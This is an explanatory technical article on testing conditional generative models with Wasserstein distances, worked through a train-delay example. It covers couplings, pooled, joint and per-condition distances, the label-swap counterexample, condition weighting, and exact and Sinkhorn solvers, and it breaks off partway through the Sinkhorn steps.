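# Testing conditional generative models with Wasserstein distances to ground truth

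## What is being compared, and what is a Wasserstein distance?

A conditional generative model, or conditional generator, takes an input, called the condition (c), and returns a random output (x) suited to it. An image model asked twice for "a cat" returns two different pictures, and a weather model started twice from the same state of the atmosphere can return two different forecasts. Since no single output is the right answer, testing such a model requires comparing distributions. One way is to draw samples from the generator and reference samples from the real process, then measure how far one set would have to move to become the other. This measure is the Wasserstein distance, which comes from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to move mass most efficiently.

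Eguchi (2026), in *Statistical Inference via Generative Models*, writes a conditional generator as x = G(c, ε), where c is the condition and ε is random noise drawn afresh for each output. For a fixed c, the outputs follow a distribution called the generator conditional, Q(x|c). Classical regression mainly estimates the average of x for a given c, whereas a generator can represent the whole distribution, including its spread, separate peaks and tails. The target is the reference conditional P(x|c), the true distribution of outputs for that condition. A perfect generator has Q(x|c) = P(x|c) for every c that occurs.

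Suppose x is a train's delay in minutes and the condition is whether the day is a weekend or a weekday, with the two classes equally common in the records. The train is 1, 4 or 7 minutes late on weekends and 11, 14 or 17 minutes late on weekdays, with equal probability within each class. These are the two conditional distributions. The marginal distribution of x ignores the class and gives each of the six delays probability 1/6. The joint distribution keeps the pairs, giving probability 1/6 to (weekend, 1), 1/6 to (weekend, 4) and so on. A generator that swaps the classes has the correct marginal distribution, but its joint distribution is wrong and each of its conditional distributions is off by ten minutes. Comparing pooled outputs would therefore miss the error, which can be detected by comparing condition-output pairs or comparing outputs class by class.

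### Three kinds of ground truth

How much a tester knows about P(x|c) varies from field to field, and it limits which comparisons are possible at all.

Testing is easiest when the tester knows the distribution, and method developers construct such cases deliberately. *Generative and Nonparametric Approaches for Conditional Distribution Estimation* (2026) uses nine synthetic models with known conditional densities, and Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise Metrics Mislead*, include a synthetic benchmark with a formula for the true distribution of the unknown quantity behind each measurement. A simulator works just as well if the tester can run it repeatedly at the same c with new random numbers, but this can require too much computation. Dumbre and Dube (2026), in *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse*, explain that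 particle physicists build conditional generators because simulators such as GEANT4, which follows particles through a detector, need so much computing power.

When the condition is a label, a dataset typically has many recorded outputs for each condition. Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026), in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, train generators to produce extra examples of rare classes in tables of data, and compute one Wasserstein distance per class between real and generated records. The rare classes, for which the generator matters most, have the fewest real records to compare against. A survey also has many outputs per condition if hundreds of respondents fit the same description. Soloveitchik, Diskin and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance*, say that computing a separate distance for each value of the condition is natural and simple when the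 condition is discrete, but clearly intractable when it is continuous.

When the condition c is continuous or very detailed, each value usually occurs once in the data, with one recorded output. *MIRA* (Sharief, Zeghal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this setting, in which the tester can draw as many outputs as desired from the generator for each condition but has only one draw from the true conditional distribution. In weather forecasting, for example, *FourCastNet 3* (2025) takes the current state of the atmosphere plus noise and generates an ensemble of possible next states, but only one next state actually occurs. Image denoising and super-resolution are similar, since a degraded photograph has one original. *One-shot Conditional Sampling* (Chatterjee, Choudhury and Hore, 2025) treats both as sampling from a conditional distribution that nobody fully observes. Simulated data can have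 the same limitation. Dumbre and Dube have about 10.8 million pairs of a parton (a quark or gluon from a collision) and the jet of particles that the detector reconstructs from it, but their condition has 26 components, several of them continuous, so in practice each parton comes with one jet.

Other conditions have no reference samples. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (2026) considers requests for combinations of attributes that never occur together in the real data. The distance to ground truth cannot be computed for these requests, because one of the two sample sets does not exist.

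### Couplings and the cost of moving mass

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to carry a pile of sand into a ditch with the least effort. In his version, all the sand at one spot must go to one destination. This is impossible if, for example, all the mass sits at 0 and half of it must go to −1 and half to 1 (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, *Statistical Optimal Transport*, 2024). Leonid Kantorovich solved this problem in 1942 by letting mass split. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution over pairs (x, x′) where x follows P and x′ follows Q. For two finite sets, it is a table with a row for each reference and a column for each output. Each entry gives the mass moved from that reference to that output, and the row and column totals must match the two distributions.

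The Wasserstein distance of order p is the cost of the cheapest coupling:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\left(\min_{\gamma}\int \|x-x'\|^p\,d\gamma(x,x')\right)^{1/p}$$

where γ ranges over all couplings. With p = 1 the cost is the average distance travelled, and machine-learning papers often call W1 the earth mover's distance. With p = 2 the cost is the average squared distance, with a square root at the end, so a few long moves weigh more heavily. Both are distances in the strict sense: they are symmetric, they obey the triangle inequality, and they are zero only when P and Q are identical. W1 is never larger than W2.

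Suppose that the train model, when the condition is "weekend", outputs delays of 2, 3 or 9 minutes with equal probability, against true delays of 1, 4 or 7. One valid coupling spreads each reference evenly over all three outputs, and mass then moves 10/3 minutes on average. Any valid coupling gives an upper bound of this kind, so W1 is at most 10/3. To find the cheapest coupling, sort both lists and match them in order:

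| Reference (minutes) | Output (minutes) | Distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | | 4/3 | 2 |

So W1 = 4/3 minutes, the squared W2 is 2, and W2 itself is about 1.41 minutes.

Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, proves that sorting is optimal by swapping partners. Imagine a matching in which two pairs cross, say 1 with 3 and 4 with 2. The squared distances add up to 4 + 4 = 8. Exchange the partners and they add up to 1 + 1 = 2. For any cost that is a strictly convex function of the difference, as the squared distance is, uncrossing a pair lowers the total, and repeated uncrossing ends at the sorted matching. The plain distance is convex but not strictly so, and there other matchings can tie with the sorted one without beating it. Chewi and colleagues prove the case of W1 through another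 formula,

$$W_1(P,Q)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|F_P(t)-F_Q(t)|\,dt$$

where F(t) is the probability of a value no greater than t. In the train example the two functions differ by 1/3 between 1 and 2 minutes, between 3 and 4, and between 7 and 9. These stretches have a total length of 4, which gives 4/3 again. The formula also covers continuous distributions and lists of unequal length. Outputs with several coordinates have no such order, and the search for the cheapest coupling becomes an optimization problem.

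W1 has a second, or dual, form that makes no mention of couplings:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{f}\left\{\mathbb{E}_P[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f(x)]\right\}$$

Here f ranges over the 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points. For the delays, let f equal 1 at one minute, 0 at two and three minutes, 1 from four to seven minutes, and −1 at nine, with straight lines between. Its average is 1 over the references and −1/3 over the outputs, a gap of 4/3. Every coupling gives an upper bound on W1, and every such f gives a lower bound. Both bounds equal 4/3 here, so this f and the coupling that gives 4/3 are optimal.

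The dual form also shows that if W1 is at most δ, the two distributions' averages of any 1-Lipschitz quantity differ by at most δ. The mean delay is one such quantity, and the two means, 4 and 14/3, differ by 2/3. Abeykoon and colleagues use the same fact to bound the harm from synthetic data. When generated records replace a share α of a classification dataset, the expected loss of a fixed classifier changes by at most αL times the class-weighted average of the per-class W1 values, where L bounds how fast the loss can change with the features.

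### Why transport distances suit the task

A railway planner can compare a W1 of 4/3 minutes directly with a timetable. Most alternative measures are not in the units of the data, and many stop giving useful values when two distributions do not overlap. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, probably the most familiar, averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities or densities. It is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that occurs under P. The delays {1, 4, 7} and {2, 3, 9} have no value in common, so their divergence is infinite. Replacing the second set with {101, 104, 107} would leave the divergence infinite but raise W1 to 100 minutes.

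The standard illustration comes from *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), which proposed W1 as a training objective for image generators. It places uniform distributions on two parallel line segments a distance θ apart. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) shows that for every nonzero θ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of it, is always log 2. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that a divergence based on overlap can show that two distributions are disjoint without showing whether they are one unit apart or ten.

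Transport distances can also be computed from samples alone, because the Wasserstein distance is defined between any two finite sets of points. This is useful because a generator of the form G(c, ε) is easy to sample from, but its density is often complicated and takes a lot of computation to evaluate, as Eguchi points out, and the real process seldom has a known density. How well the distance between samples estimates the distance between the underlying distributions is a separate question, and a difficult one in high dimension. There are ways around the trouble with Kullback-Leibler, such as computing it from histograms of one jet quantity at a time, as Dumbre and Dube do. But the result then depends on the choice of bins, and the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of quantities compared together.

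### The distance between individual outputs

The definition of W_p depends on a distance between individual outputs, ‖x − x′‖, which Nguyen calls the ground metric. The tester has to choose this metric, and the choice can matter as much as everything else in the calculation. Chewi and colleagues show that if the distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 otherwise, W_1 equals the total variation distance. For two distributions that each put all their mass on a single point, that distance is 1 whenever the points differ, however close they are. A Wasserstein distance reflects how far apart outputs are only through the ground metric, so it also inherits the metric's faults. For example, if an output consists of a delay in minutes and a number of passengers, converting the delay to seconds makes it count sixty times as much.

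The default distance for images and maps is the pixelwise Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels. A well-known problem in weather forecasting is that squared error counts a misplaced storm twice, once for its absence from the right place and once for its presence in the wrong one (*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, 2025). If the true map is a single pixel of value 1 on a background of zeros, a forecast with the bright pixel one step to the side is at distance √2 from the truth, the same as a forecast with the pixel at the other end of the map. A blank forecast is at distance 1. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions that each sit on a single point equals the distance between the points (Panaretos and Zemel, *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, 2018), so a generator that always draws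 the storm one pixel off scores √2, while one that never draws a storm gets a better score of 1. The optimal coupling doesn't fix this, because it moves whole images onto whole images and never shifts a storm within one. For this reason, many evaluations of image models measure distances between features from a neural network, which replaces one choice of ground metric with another.

### Why mean squared error will not do

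A simpler test would generate one output for each recorded condition, take the squared distance to the recorded output, and average. This is the mean squared error, and it suits a target that c fully determines. For a variable target it measures something else. Given c, let the generated output and the recorded one be independent draws. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-x'\|^2=\mathrm{Var}\,P+\mathrm{Var}\,Q+\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2$$

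where μ stands for the mean and Var for the total variance of each conditional. The generator's own spread counts entirely against it, even where it is exactly the right spread. Three weekend generators show the effect:

| Weekend delays generated | Mean squared error | W1 | Squared W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 minutes | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 1, 4 or 7 minutes (perfect) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 or 9 minutes | 16 | 4/3 | 2 |

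The model with the lowest mean squared error predicts the same delay every weekend, and the perfect generator has twice its error. This factor of two holds in general. *Expectations vs. Realities* (2026) proves that no predictor, randomized or otherwise, has a lower mean squared error than the conditional mean. A generator that samples from the true conditional distribution has exactly twice that minimum error, a result that *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) applies to image restoration. The factor goes back to *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), by Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli, which proves that perfectly realistic outputs never require more than twice the minimum error.

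A model trained to minimize squared error therefore drifts toward the conditional mean. *FourCastNet 3* describes the result in weather models as a blurry estimator, and Dumbre and Dube describe a compressed range of generated values in physics. Mean squared error still carries some information about the distributions. Soloveitchik and colleagues prove that it is never smaller than the squared W2 between the two conditionals, averaged over conditions, and the values in the table are consistent with this (6 against 6, 12 against 0, 16 against 2). An error near zero would therefore show that the generator is good. But when the target is variable, even a perfect generator cannot reach an error near zero, and ranking models by error may reverse their ranking by distributional accuracy. Baattrup and colleagues found such reversals between pointwise and distributional scores on both a synthetic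 benchmark, where the true distribution is known, and a realistic reconstruction problem from particle physics.

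## Should outputs be pooled, paired with their conditions, or compared condition by condition?

A test set contains conditions as well as outputs, and the tester has to decide how to use the conditions. Suppose the generator receives conditions from the same distribution as the reference data, so only its outputs can be wrong. The tester can then choose among three distances.

The pooled distance ignores the conditions and compares all references with all outputs, so it is the Wasserstein distance between the marginal distributions P(x) and Q(x).

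The joint distance keeps each output attached to its condition and compares the pairs (c, x). A coupling may match a reference with an output from a different condition, but it pays for doing so. In squared form the joint distance is

$$J_\beta=\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_\gamma\left[\|x-x'\|^2+\beta\,\|c-c'\|^2\right]$$

where γ ranges over the couplings of reference pairs (c, x) with generator pairs (c′, x′). The number β is the condition weight, the price of moving mass between conditions. With β = 1 this is the ordinary squared W2 between the two joint distributions.

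The per-condition distance compares P(x|c) with Q(x|c) separately for each condition and then averages over conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[W_2^2\big(P(x|c),\,Q(x|c)\big)\right]$$

Most papers call it the conditional Wasserstein distance.

These distances can disagree sharply even on the train delays, which are 1, 4 or 7 minutes on weekends and 11, 14 or 17 minutes on weekdays. Give the weekend the code 0 and the weekday the code 1. Four generators then have the following scores, all in squared form:

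| Generator | Mean squared error | Per-condition | Joint (β = 1) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 4 on weekends, 14 on weekdays | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ignores the class, draws from all six delays | 62 | 36 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swaps the classes | 112 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

### Why the scores come in a fixed order

No value in the table is larger than the one to its left. Soloveitchik and colleagues prove that this holds for every generator:

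$$\text{mean squared error}\;\ge\;\text{per-condition}\;\ge\;\text{joint}\;\ge\;\text{pooled}$$

The proof uses only the definition of a coupling. For a fixed condition c, the mean squared error pairs each recorded output with the output generated for the same condition. This pairing is a valid coupling of P(x|c) and Q(x|c), so the optimal coupling has a mean squared distance no larger than this one's. Averaging over c gives the inequality on the left, which holds whether or not the generated output is independent of the recorded one.

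The joint distance cannot be larger than the per-condition distance. Suppose we draw a condition c, draw (x, x′) from the optimal coupling for that condition, and attach c to both. Then (c, x) follows the reference joint distribution and (c, x′) follows the generator's, so this is a valid coupling of the pairs. It moves no mass between conditions, so β has no effect and the coupling gives exactly the per-condition distance. The joint distance is the minimum over all couplings of the pairs, including this one.

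The last inequality holds because an optimal coupling of the pairs also couples the pooled references with the pooled outputs once the conditions are ignored. The transport cost of this pooled coupling is the joint cost minus a nonnegative penalty for changing condition, and the pooled distance is at most this transport cost.

The same steps prove the ordering for W1, with plain distances in place of squares. They also show that a large pooled distance is enough to reject a generator and that a mean squared error near zero is enough to accept one. These two scores can differ widely. For the generator that swaps the classes, the pooled distance is 0 and the mean squared error is 112.

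The joint distance uses the conditions and is still a single transport problem. In the table, however, it gives the swapped generator a better score (1) than the generator that always predicts the class average (6). The per-condition distance reverses this order, with scores of 100 for the swapped generator and 6 for the class-average generator.

### The label swap

Developers often train a conditional generator by minimizing a distance between joint distributions, expecting the conditional distributions to be close too. Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching*, give a simple example in which the joint distance is a very poor guide to the distance between the conditional distributions. The reference puts half its mass at (c, x) = (0, 0) and half at (1, n), where n is any number greater than 1. The generator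 swaps the outputs, putting half its mass at (0, n) and half at (1, 0).

The pooled distance is 0, because both sets of outputs are half zeros and half n's. For the joint W1, the points can be matched by moving either every output by n or every condition by 1. The second move is shorter, so the joint W1 is 1. The per-condition comparison allows only outputs to move. All the mass must travel from 0 to n at c = 0 and from n to 0 at c = 1, so the average per-condition W1 is n.

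As n grows, the per-condition distance grows without limit while the joint distance stays at 1, so no fixed multiple of the joint distance bounds the per-condition distance from above.

A joint distance of exactly zero would still be conclusive, because the two joint distributions would be identical and their conditional distributions would agree for every condition, except perhaps for a set of conditions with probability zero. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use this argument to justify their training objective in *Wasserstein Generative Learning of Conditional Distribution*. Small positive distances are harder to interpret, and they are the best a tester can expect from a trained model.

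According to Chemseddine and colleagues, *Conditional Wasserstein Generator* (Kim, Lee and Paik, 2023) claimed that the joint W1 equals the average per-condition W1. The label swap is a counterexample, even under that paper's metric, which adds the distance between conditions to the distance between outputs.

Liu and colleagues make a related mistake. They prove that the joint error of their trained generator is at most of order N^(−1/(d+q)), where N is the number of training pairs and d and q are the dimensions of the condition and the output. They then state the same rate for the average error of the conditional distributions. In the proof, they claim that the average per-condition W1 is no larger than the joint W1, but the inequality goes the other way, because the best coupling of the pairs may move mass between conditions. In the label swap, their inequality would hold only if n ≤ 1.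 The joint result is unaffected, but the conditional one needs a different proof.

The joint distance can bound the per-condition distance when the conditional distributions change gradually with c. Chemseddine and colleagues mention an earlier inequality of this kind, which requires bounded data and sufficiently regular conditional densities. The label swap lacks this regularity because the output jumps by n when the condition changes by 1.

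### Why Kullback-Leibler divergence has no such gap

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, comparing joint distributions and averaging over conditions give the same answer. Write the joint density as the density of the condition times the conditional density of the output. The condition has the same density p(c) on both sides, and it cancels:

$$\log\frac{p(c)\,p(x|c)}{p(c)\,q(x|c)}=\log\frac{p(x|c)}{q(x|c)}$$

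Averaging the left side over the reference pairs gives the joint divergence, and averaging the right side over outputs and then over conditions gives the mean per-condition divergence. These are equal by the chain rule when the conditions have the same distribution.

Both divergences are infinite in the full label swap, but they are finite if the generator swaps the outputs only one time in ten. The reference always produces the correct output and the generator produces it with probability 0.9, so both divergences are log(1/0.9), about 0.105. The joint W1 is 0.1 and the average per-condition W1 is 0.1n.

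The difference arises because a Wasserstein distance penalizes small errors less than large ones, which is also what makes transport distances attractive. In the joint version, an output under the wrong condition can count as a small error because it can be close to a correct pair. Kullback-Leibler divergence does not take closeness into account, which is also why its value of 0.105 does not depend on n. The chain rule does not help a tester who pools the outputs, because the pooled divergence here is zero.

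### Couplings that leave the condition alone

If the trouble is that mass can change condition, one remedy is to forbid it. Chemseddine and colleagues restrict the minimum to couplings of the pairs under which c = c′ with probability one:

$$W_{p,c}^p=\min_{\gamma:\;c=c'}\;\mathbb{E}_\gamma\,\|x-x'\|^p$$

They prove that this restricted problem gives exactly the per-condition distance:

$$W_{p,c}^p=\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[W_p^p\big(P(x|c),\,Q(x|c)\big)\right]$$

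The gluing construction from the ordering above proves half of the result. It combines optimal couplings for the separate conditions into one restricted coupling whose transport cost is the average on the right-hand side, so the restricted minimum is at most that average. For the other half, any restricted coupling, conditioned on c, is a coupling of P(x|c) and Q(x|c), so its transport cost there is at least W_p^p for that condition. Averaging over conditions shows that the restricted minimum is at least the right-hand side. An optimal restricted coupling must also be optimal within almost every condition, because otherwise its average cost would exceed the minimum.

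Gluing the couplings together is trivial with two classes, but with a continuum of conditions the proof must also show that the optimal couplings can be chosen to vary measurably with c, so that they can be integrated. Hosseini, Hsu and Taghvaei (2023), in *Conditional Optimal Transport on Function Spaces*, establish the same structure for general cost functions and infinite-dimensional outputs. In one of their applications, the condition is a few noisy pressure measurements and the output is the permeability of rock at every point of a region.

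The group behind the mistaken equality also used restricted couplings. *Wasserstein Geodesic Generator for Conditional Distributions* (2023), by Kim, Lee, Paik and two others, bounds the average per-condition distance by a minimum over "conditional sub-couplings", which come from couplings of the conditional distributions. The paper uses this bound as a training objective because computing a Wasserstein distance for every value of c is infeasible. Chemseddine and colleagues comment that the bound only restates the average and does not connect it to the joint distributions.

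For W2, the theorem averages the squared distances, which matters when comparing published numbers. If W2 is 0 for one of two equally common conditions and 4 for the other, the mean square is 8 and its root is about 2.83, whereas the plain average of the distances is 2. Only the mean square is the optimal value of a single transport problem. For W1, the theorem uses the plain average.

The dual form of W1, which replaces couplings with test functions, shows what the restriction achieves. When conditions and outputs lie in bounded, closed sets, the average per-condition W1 is

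$$\sup_f\left\{\mathbb{E}_{P}[f(c,x)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f(c,x)]\right\}$$

where f may change by at most ‖x − x′‖ when the output changes from x to x′ and the condition stays fixed. Apart from mild technical requirements (f must be bounded and upper semicontinuous), there is no limit on how fast f changes with c. In the label swap, choose f(0, x) = −x and f(1, x) = x. Its average is n/2 over the reference and −n/2 over the generator, a difference of n, which is the per-condition distance.

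The joint W1 excludes this f because it requires test functions to be 1-Lipschitz in the pair (c, x), and at x = n this f jumps from −n to n when c goes from 0 to 1. Any function that meets the requirement satisfies f(0, 0) − f(1, 0) ≤ 1 and f(1, n) − f(0, n) ≤ 1. The gap between the averages is half the sum of these two differences, so it is at most 1. For the pooled distance, f cannot depend on c, and the gap is 0. Each of these three sets of functions contains the next, so each distance is at least as large as the next.

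The dual also affects the training of conditional Wasserstein GANs, in which a second network, the critic, serves as f. The critic corresponds to the per-condition distance if it is Lipschitz only in the output, and to the joint distance if it is Lipschitz in both arguments. Chemseddine and colleagues note that earlier work derived the per-condition objective by swapping a maximum with an average without enough justification. Their theorem justifies the swap for bounded data.

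### How much should a change of condition cost?

Between allowing mass to change condition and forbidding it lies a continuous range, which the condition weight β controls. Take two equally common classes whose outputs are always −2 and +2, and let the generator swap them. Mass that stays in its class has to travel a distance of 4, at a squared cost of 16. If moving between the classes costs β, mass can instead change class and leave its output where it is. The squared joint distance is then

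$$J_\beta=\min(\beta,\,16)$$

The score equals β, which the tester sets, until β reaches 16. It is 1 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 10, although the generator and its errors are the same. Beyond 16, the score stays at the per-condition distance.

The threshold depends on the data. For the swapped train classes the per-condition distance is 100, which might suggest that β = 100 is enough, but at that weight the joint distance is only 66. The cheapest coupling is a mixture. It is cheap to keep a few trains in their own class, such as the weekend train that is 7 minutes late, which can go to the generator's weekend delay of 11 minutes for a cost of 16. Others, such as the weekend train that is 1 minute late, still save a lot by changing class. As β rises, more of the mass stays put:

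| Condition weight β | Squared joint distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 |
| 50 | 38.7 |
| 100 | 66 |
| 202 or more | 100 |

This can happen without an explicit weight. As Chemseddine and colleagues point out, multiplying the condition by √β before computing an ordinary squared W2 has the same effect, so the units of the condition set a weight even if the tester never mentions one. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies the squared distances between conditions by a million. If the conditions are digits coded 0 to 9, changing the condition adds a squared distance of 1 when a generator confuses 3 with 4, and 81 when it confuses 0 with 9. A one-hot code, which represents each label by a list of zeros with a single one, puts any two different labels at a squared distance of 2. None of these recodings changes the per-condition distance, provided that different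 conditions keep different codes.

At β = 0 changing condition is free and the joint distance is the pooled distance. As β grows, the joint distance never falls, and it converges to the per-condition distance. Chemseddine and colleagues prove this by first bounding how much mass can change condition. Let D be the squared per-condition distance. A coupling that leaves the conditions alone costs D whatever the weight, so the optimal joint coupling costs at most D. Part of that cost is β times the mean squared change in condition, which gives

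$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c-c'\|^2\le\frac{D}{\beta}$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as β increases, so in the limit the coupling cannot move mass between conditions. Any such coupling has a transport cost of at least D, and the joint distance therefore rises to D. Hosseini and colleagues use a similar limit and trace the idea to earlier work on maps that transport one coordinate after another. Those maps also appear as limits of transport problems with unequal costs.

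Chemseddine and colleagues show the effect of the weight β on images. They start with images of random noise, give each one a digit label, and change the images step by step to reduce an approximate joint distance to labelled handwritten digits. The experiment uses no neural network, so the results reflect the distance and not the quality of a trained model. As β increases from 1 to 5, the images match their labels better, and at 5 all images with the same label show the same digit.

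However, a very large weight does not suit every dataset. If each condition occurs only once in the test data, such a weight matches each generated output with the true output for the same condition, just as the mean squared error does.

### Which distance to report

The per-condition distance is the right one for testing the usual claim that a conditional generator reproduces P(x|c). It does not depend on the units of the condition, and it is zero only if the conditional distributions agree for almost every c, but it requires enough reference samples for each condition.

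Because the per-condition distance is an average, it can hide a serious failure in a rare condition. If the average W1 is 0.2 minutes, a condition that occurs 1% of the time could have a distance of 20 minutes if the distances for all other conditions were zero. A tester who cares about rare conditions should report their distances separately, or weight all conditions equally and say so.

The joint distance makes sense when a near miss in the condition is a small error. For example, if the condition is a temperature from a thermometer accurate to one degree, a generator that responds to 20 degrees with the correct distribution for 20.1 degrees makes only a small error, even if the outputs change quickly with temperature. β can then be interpreted as the number of squared minutes of delay that the tester considers as bad as one squared degree. The joint distance can also be used when the generator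 and the reference data have different distributions of conditions. The restricted problem has no solution in that case, because no coupling can leave every condition unchanged. A report of a joint distance should include β and the coding of the conditions, and preferably the score at several weights. If the score is still rising at the largest weight, it is only a lower bound on the per-condition distance.

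The pooled distance compares the whole population of generated outputs with the whole population of reference outputs. A railway planner who needs a realistic mix of delays across the week, and will never look at weekends separately, can reasonably use it. It is also the only one of the three distances available when the reference outputs come without recorded conditions. A large pooled distance shows that the conditional distributions are wrong, but even a generator that ignores its input can have a pooled distance of zero.

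This limitation also appears with trained image generators. Chemseddine and colleagues train class-conditional models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and vary how strongly the training couplings penalize a change of class. They score the models with the Fréchet inception distance, a pooled comparison of image features in which lower is better. The model with the weakest penalty scores 4.97, although its images do not match their classes. A model whose training couplings never change class produces the correct classes and scores only slightly better, at 4.92.

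## How is the distance computed from samples?

Testers have only samples from P(x|c) and Q(x|c), so they compute the empirical distance, which is the Wasserstein distance between two finite sets of samples. If each output is a single number, sorting finds the optimal coupling. Otherwise, testers have to search for it, and the computation this takes limits how many samples they can use.

### Matching two sets of samples

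Suppose there are n references and n outputs, all with equal weight. The empirical distance is then the cost of the best one-to-one matching:

$$W_p^p=\min_{\sigma}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-x'_{\sigma(i)}\|^p$$

where σ ranges over the permutations of 1, ..., n. Couplings may split mass, but here splitting never lowers the cost. A coupling of the two sets is a table whose rows and columns each sum to 1/n. As Panaretos and Zemel point out, the extreme points of this set of tables are the one-to-one matchings. Every other table is a weighted average of matchings, so its cost is the same weighted average of their costs and cannot be below the cheapest.

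When the two sets differ in size or the samples have unequal weights, mass may have to split. Let a_i and b_j be the weights of reference i and output j, and let M_ij be the cost of moving a unit of mass between them, such as the squared distance. The cheapest coupling solves a linear program:

$$\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}M_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_j\gamma_{ij}=a_i,\quad\sum_i\gamma_{ij}=b_j$$

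For example, suppose the references are three weekend delays of 1, 4 and 7 minutes, and there are only two outputs, 2 and 9 minutes. Each reference has weight 1/3 and each output has weight 1/2. The best coupling matches the 1-minute delay to 2 and the 7-minute delay to 9, and splits the weight of the 4-minute delay equally between the two outputs. W1 is 13/6, or about 2.17 minutes. This coupling uses four of the six possible pairs. In general, some optimal coupling of n references and m outputs uses at most n + m − 1 of the nm pairs, and the fastest recent solvers depend on this.

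### Exact solvers

Trying every matching is infeasible, since even 20 samples a side allow about 2.4 × 10^18 of them. Exact solvers instead assign a number α_i to each reference and β_j to each output, so that α_i + β_j ≤ M_ij for every pair. Each unit of mass moved from i to j adds M_ij to a coupling's total, which is at least α_i + β_j, so every coupling has a total of at least Σa_iα_i + Σb_jβ_j. A coupling whose total equals this bound is therefore optimal.

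For the weekend generator that outputs 2, 3 or 9 minutes, we can give each reference a dual value of 0 and each output a dual value equal to its squared distance from the nearest reference, which is 1, 1 and 4 respectively. No pair's dual values sum to more than the squared distance between its members, so (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2 is a valid lower bound. The sorted matching also gives a squared W2 of 2, so it is optimal.

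*Block Coordinate Descent Network Simplex Methods for Optimal Transport* (Li and Yamashita, 2025) describes how the network simplex method finds such a coupling. The method starts from any coupling that uses at most n + m − 1 pairs and computes a dual value for each sample, so that the two values in each of those pairs add up to the pair's cost. It then looks for an unused pair whose dual values add up to more than its cost, and lowers the total cost by moving as much mass onto that pair as the row and column totals allow. It stops when no such pair remains. Li and Yamashita's variant searches only a block of pairs at a time, always including the pairs in use. It still reaches an exact solution, and was up to tens of times faster than the classical method in their experiments.

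Panaretos and Zemel report that the best exact algorithms take on the order of n³ log n steps for n samples in the worst case, so doubling the number of samples makes the calculation take roughly eight times as long. In *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples* (2022), Papp and Sherlock ran exact solvers on up to 1,000 samples from each distribution and noted that network-flow methods are often faster in practice than the classical Hungarian algorithm for matching. Most evaluators will use a library. According to *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026), the Python library POT has a variant of network simplex, and Julia's OptimalTransport.jl has a shortest-path method.

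### Ten small problems or one large one

An exact solver's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of points, so computing a separate distance for each condition is faster than computing one joint distance. Suppose a tester has 10 conditions, with 1,000 references and 1,000 outputs for each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the solver needs about 1,000³ = 10^9 steps per condition, or 10^10 in all. The joint distance is a single problem with 10,000 points on each side and takes about 10^12 steps, 100 times as many. With k equally large conditions, the joint distance takes about k² times as many steps.

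Memory use follows the same pattern. The joint cost matrix has 10^8 entries and takes 800 MB at eight bytes per entry, while each of the ten small matrices takes 8 MB. At a million points a side, a full matrix would take 8 TB, a hundred times the memory of an 80 GB graphics processor (GPU).

The per-condition distance, as Chemseddine and colleagues define it, never moves mass between conditions, so the problem splits into a separate one for each condition. Cheng and Schwing (2025), in *The Curse of Conditions*, get the same split when training image generators by setting the cost of any match between different classes to infinity. A joint distance with a finite condition weight β does not split this way, so reporting it at five weights requires solving the full problem five times.

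### The Sinkhorn algorithm

In 2013 Marco Cuturi proposed adding a term to the transport cost that makes the problem much easier to solve. The smoothed cost is

$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\;\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}M_{ij}+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\log\frac{\gamma_{ij}}{a_ib_j}$$

where γ ranges over the couplings and ε > 0 is the smoothing parameter. The second sum, the entropy term, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between γ and the independent coupling, which spreads every reference over all outputs in proportion to their weights. It penalizes concentrated couplings, so the solution moves at least a little mass between every pair.

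Setting the derivative with respect to γ_ij to zero, with a multiplier for each row and column total, shows that the solution has the form

$$\gamma_{ij}=u_i\,K_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad K_{ij}=e^{-M_{ij}/\varepsilon}$$

The nm unknowns therefore reduce to n + m scaling factors, which the Sinkhorn algorithm finds as follows:

1. Compute the kernel matrix K. Its entries are near 1 for close pairs and near 0 for distant ones.
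2. Set every v_j to 1.
3. Set u_i = a_i / Σ_j K_ij v_j, which makes every row total correct.
4. Set v_j = b_j / Σ_i K_ij u_i, which makes every column total correct but disturbs the rows.
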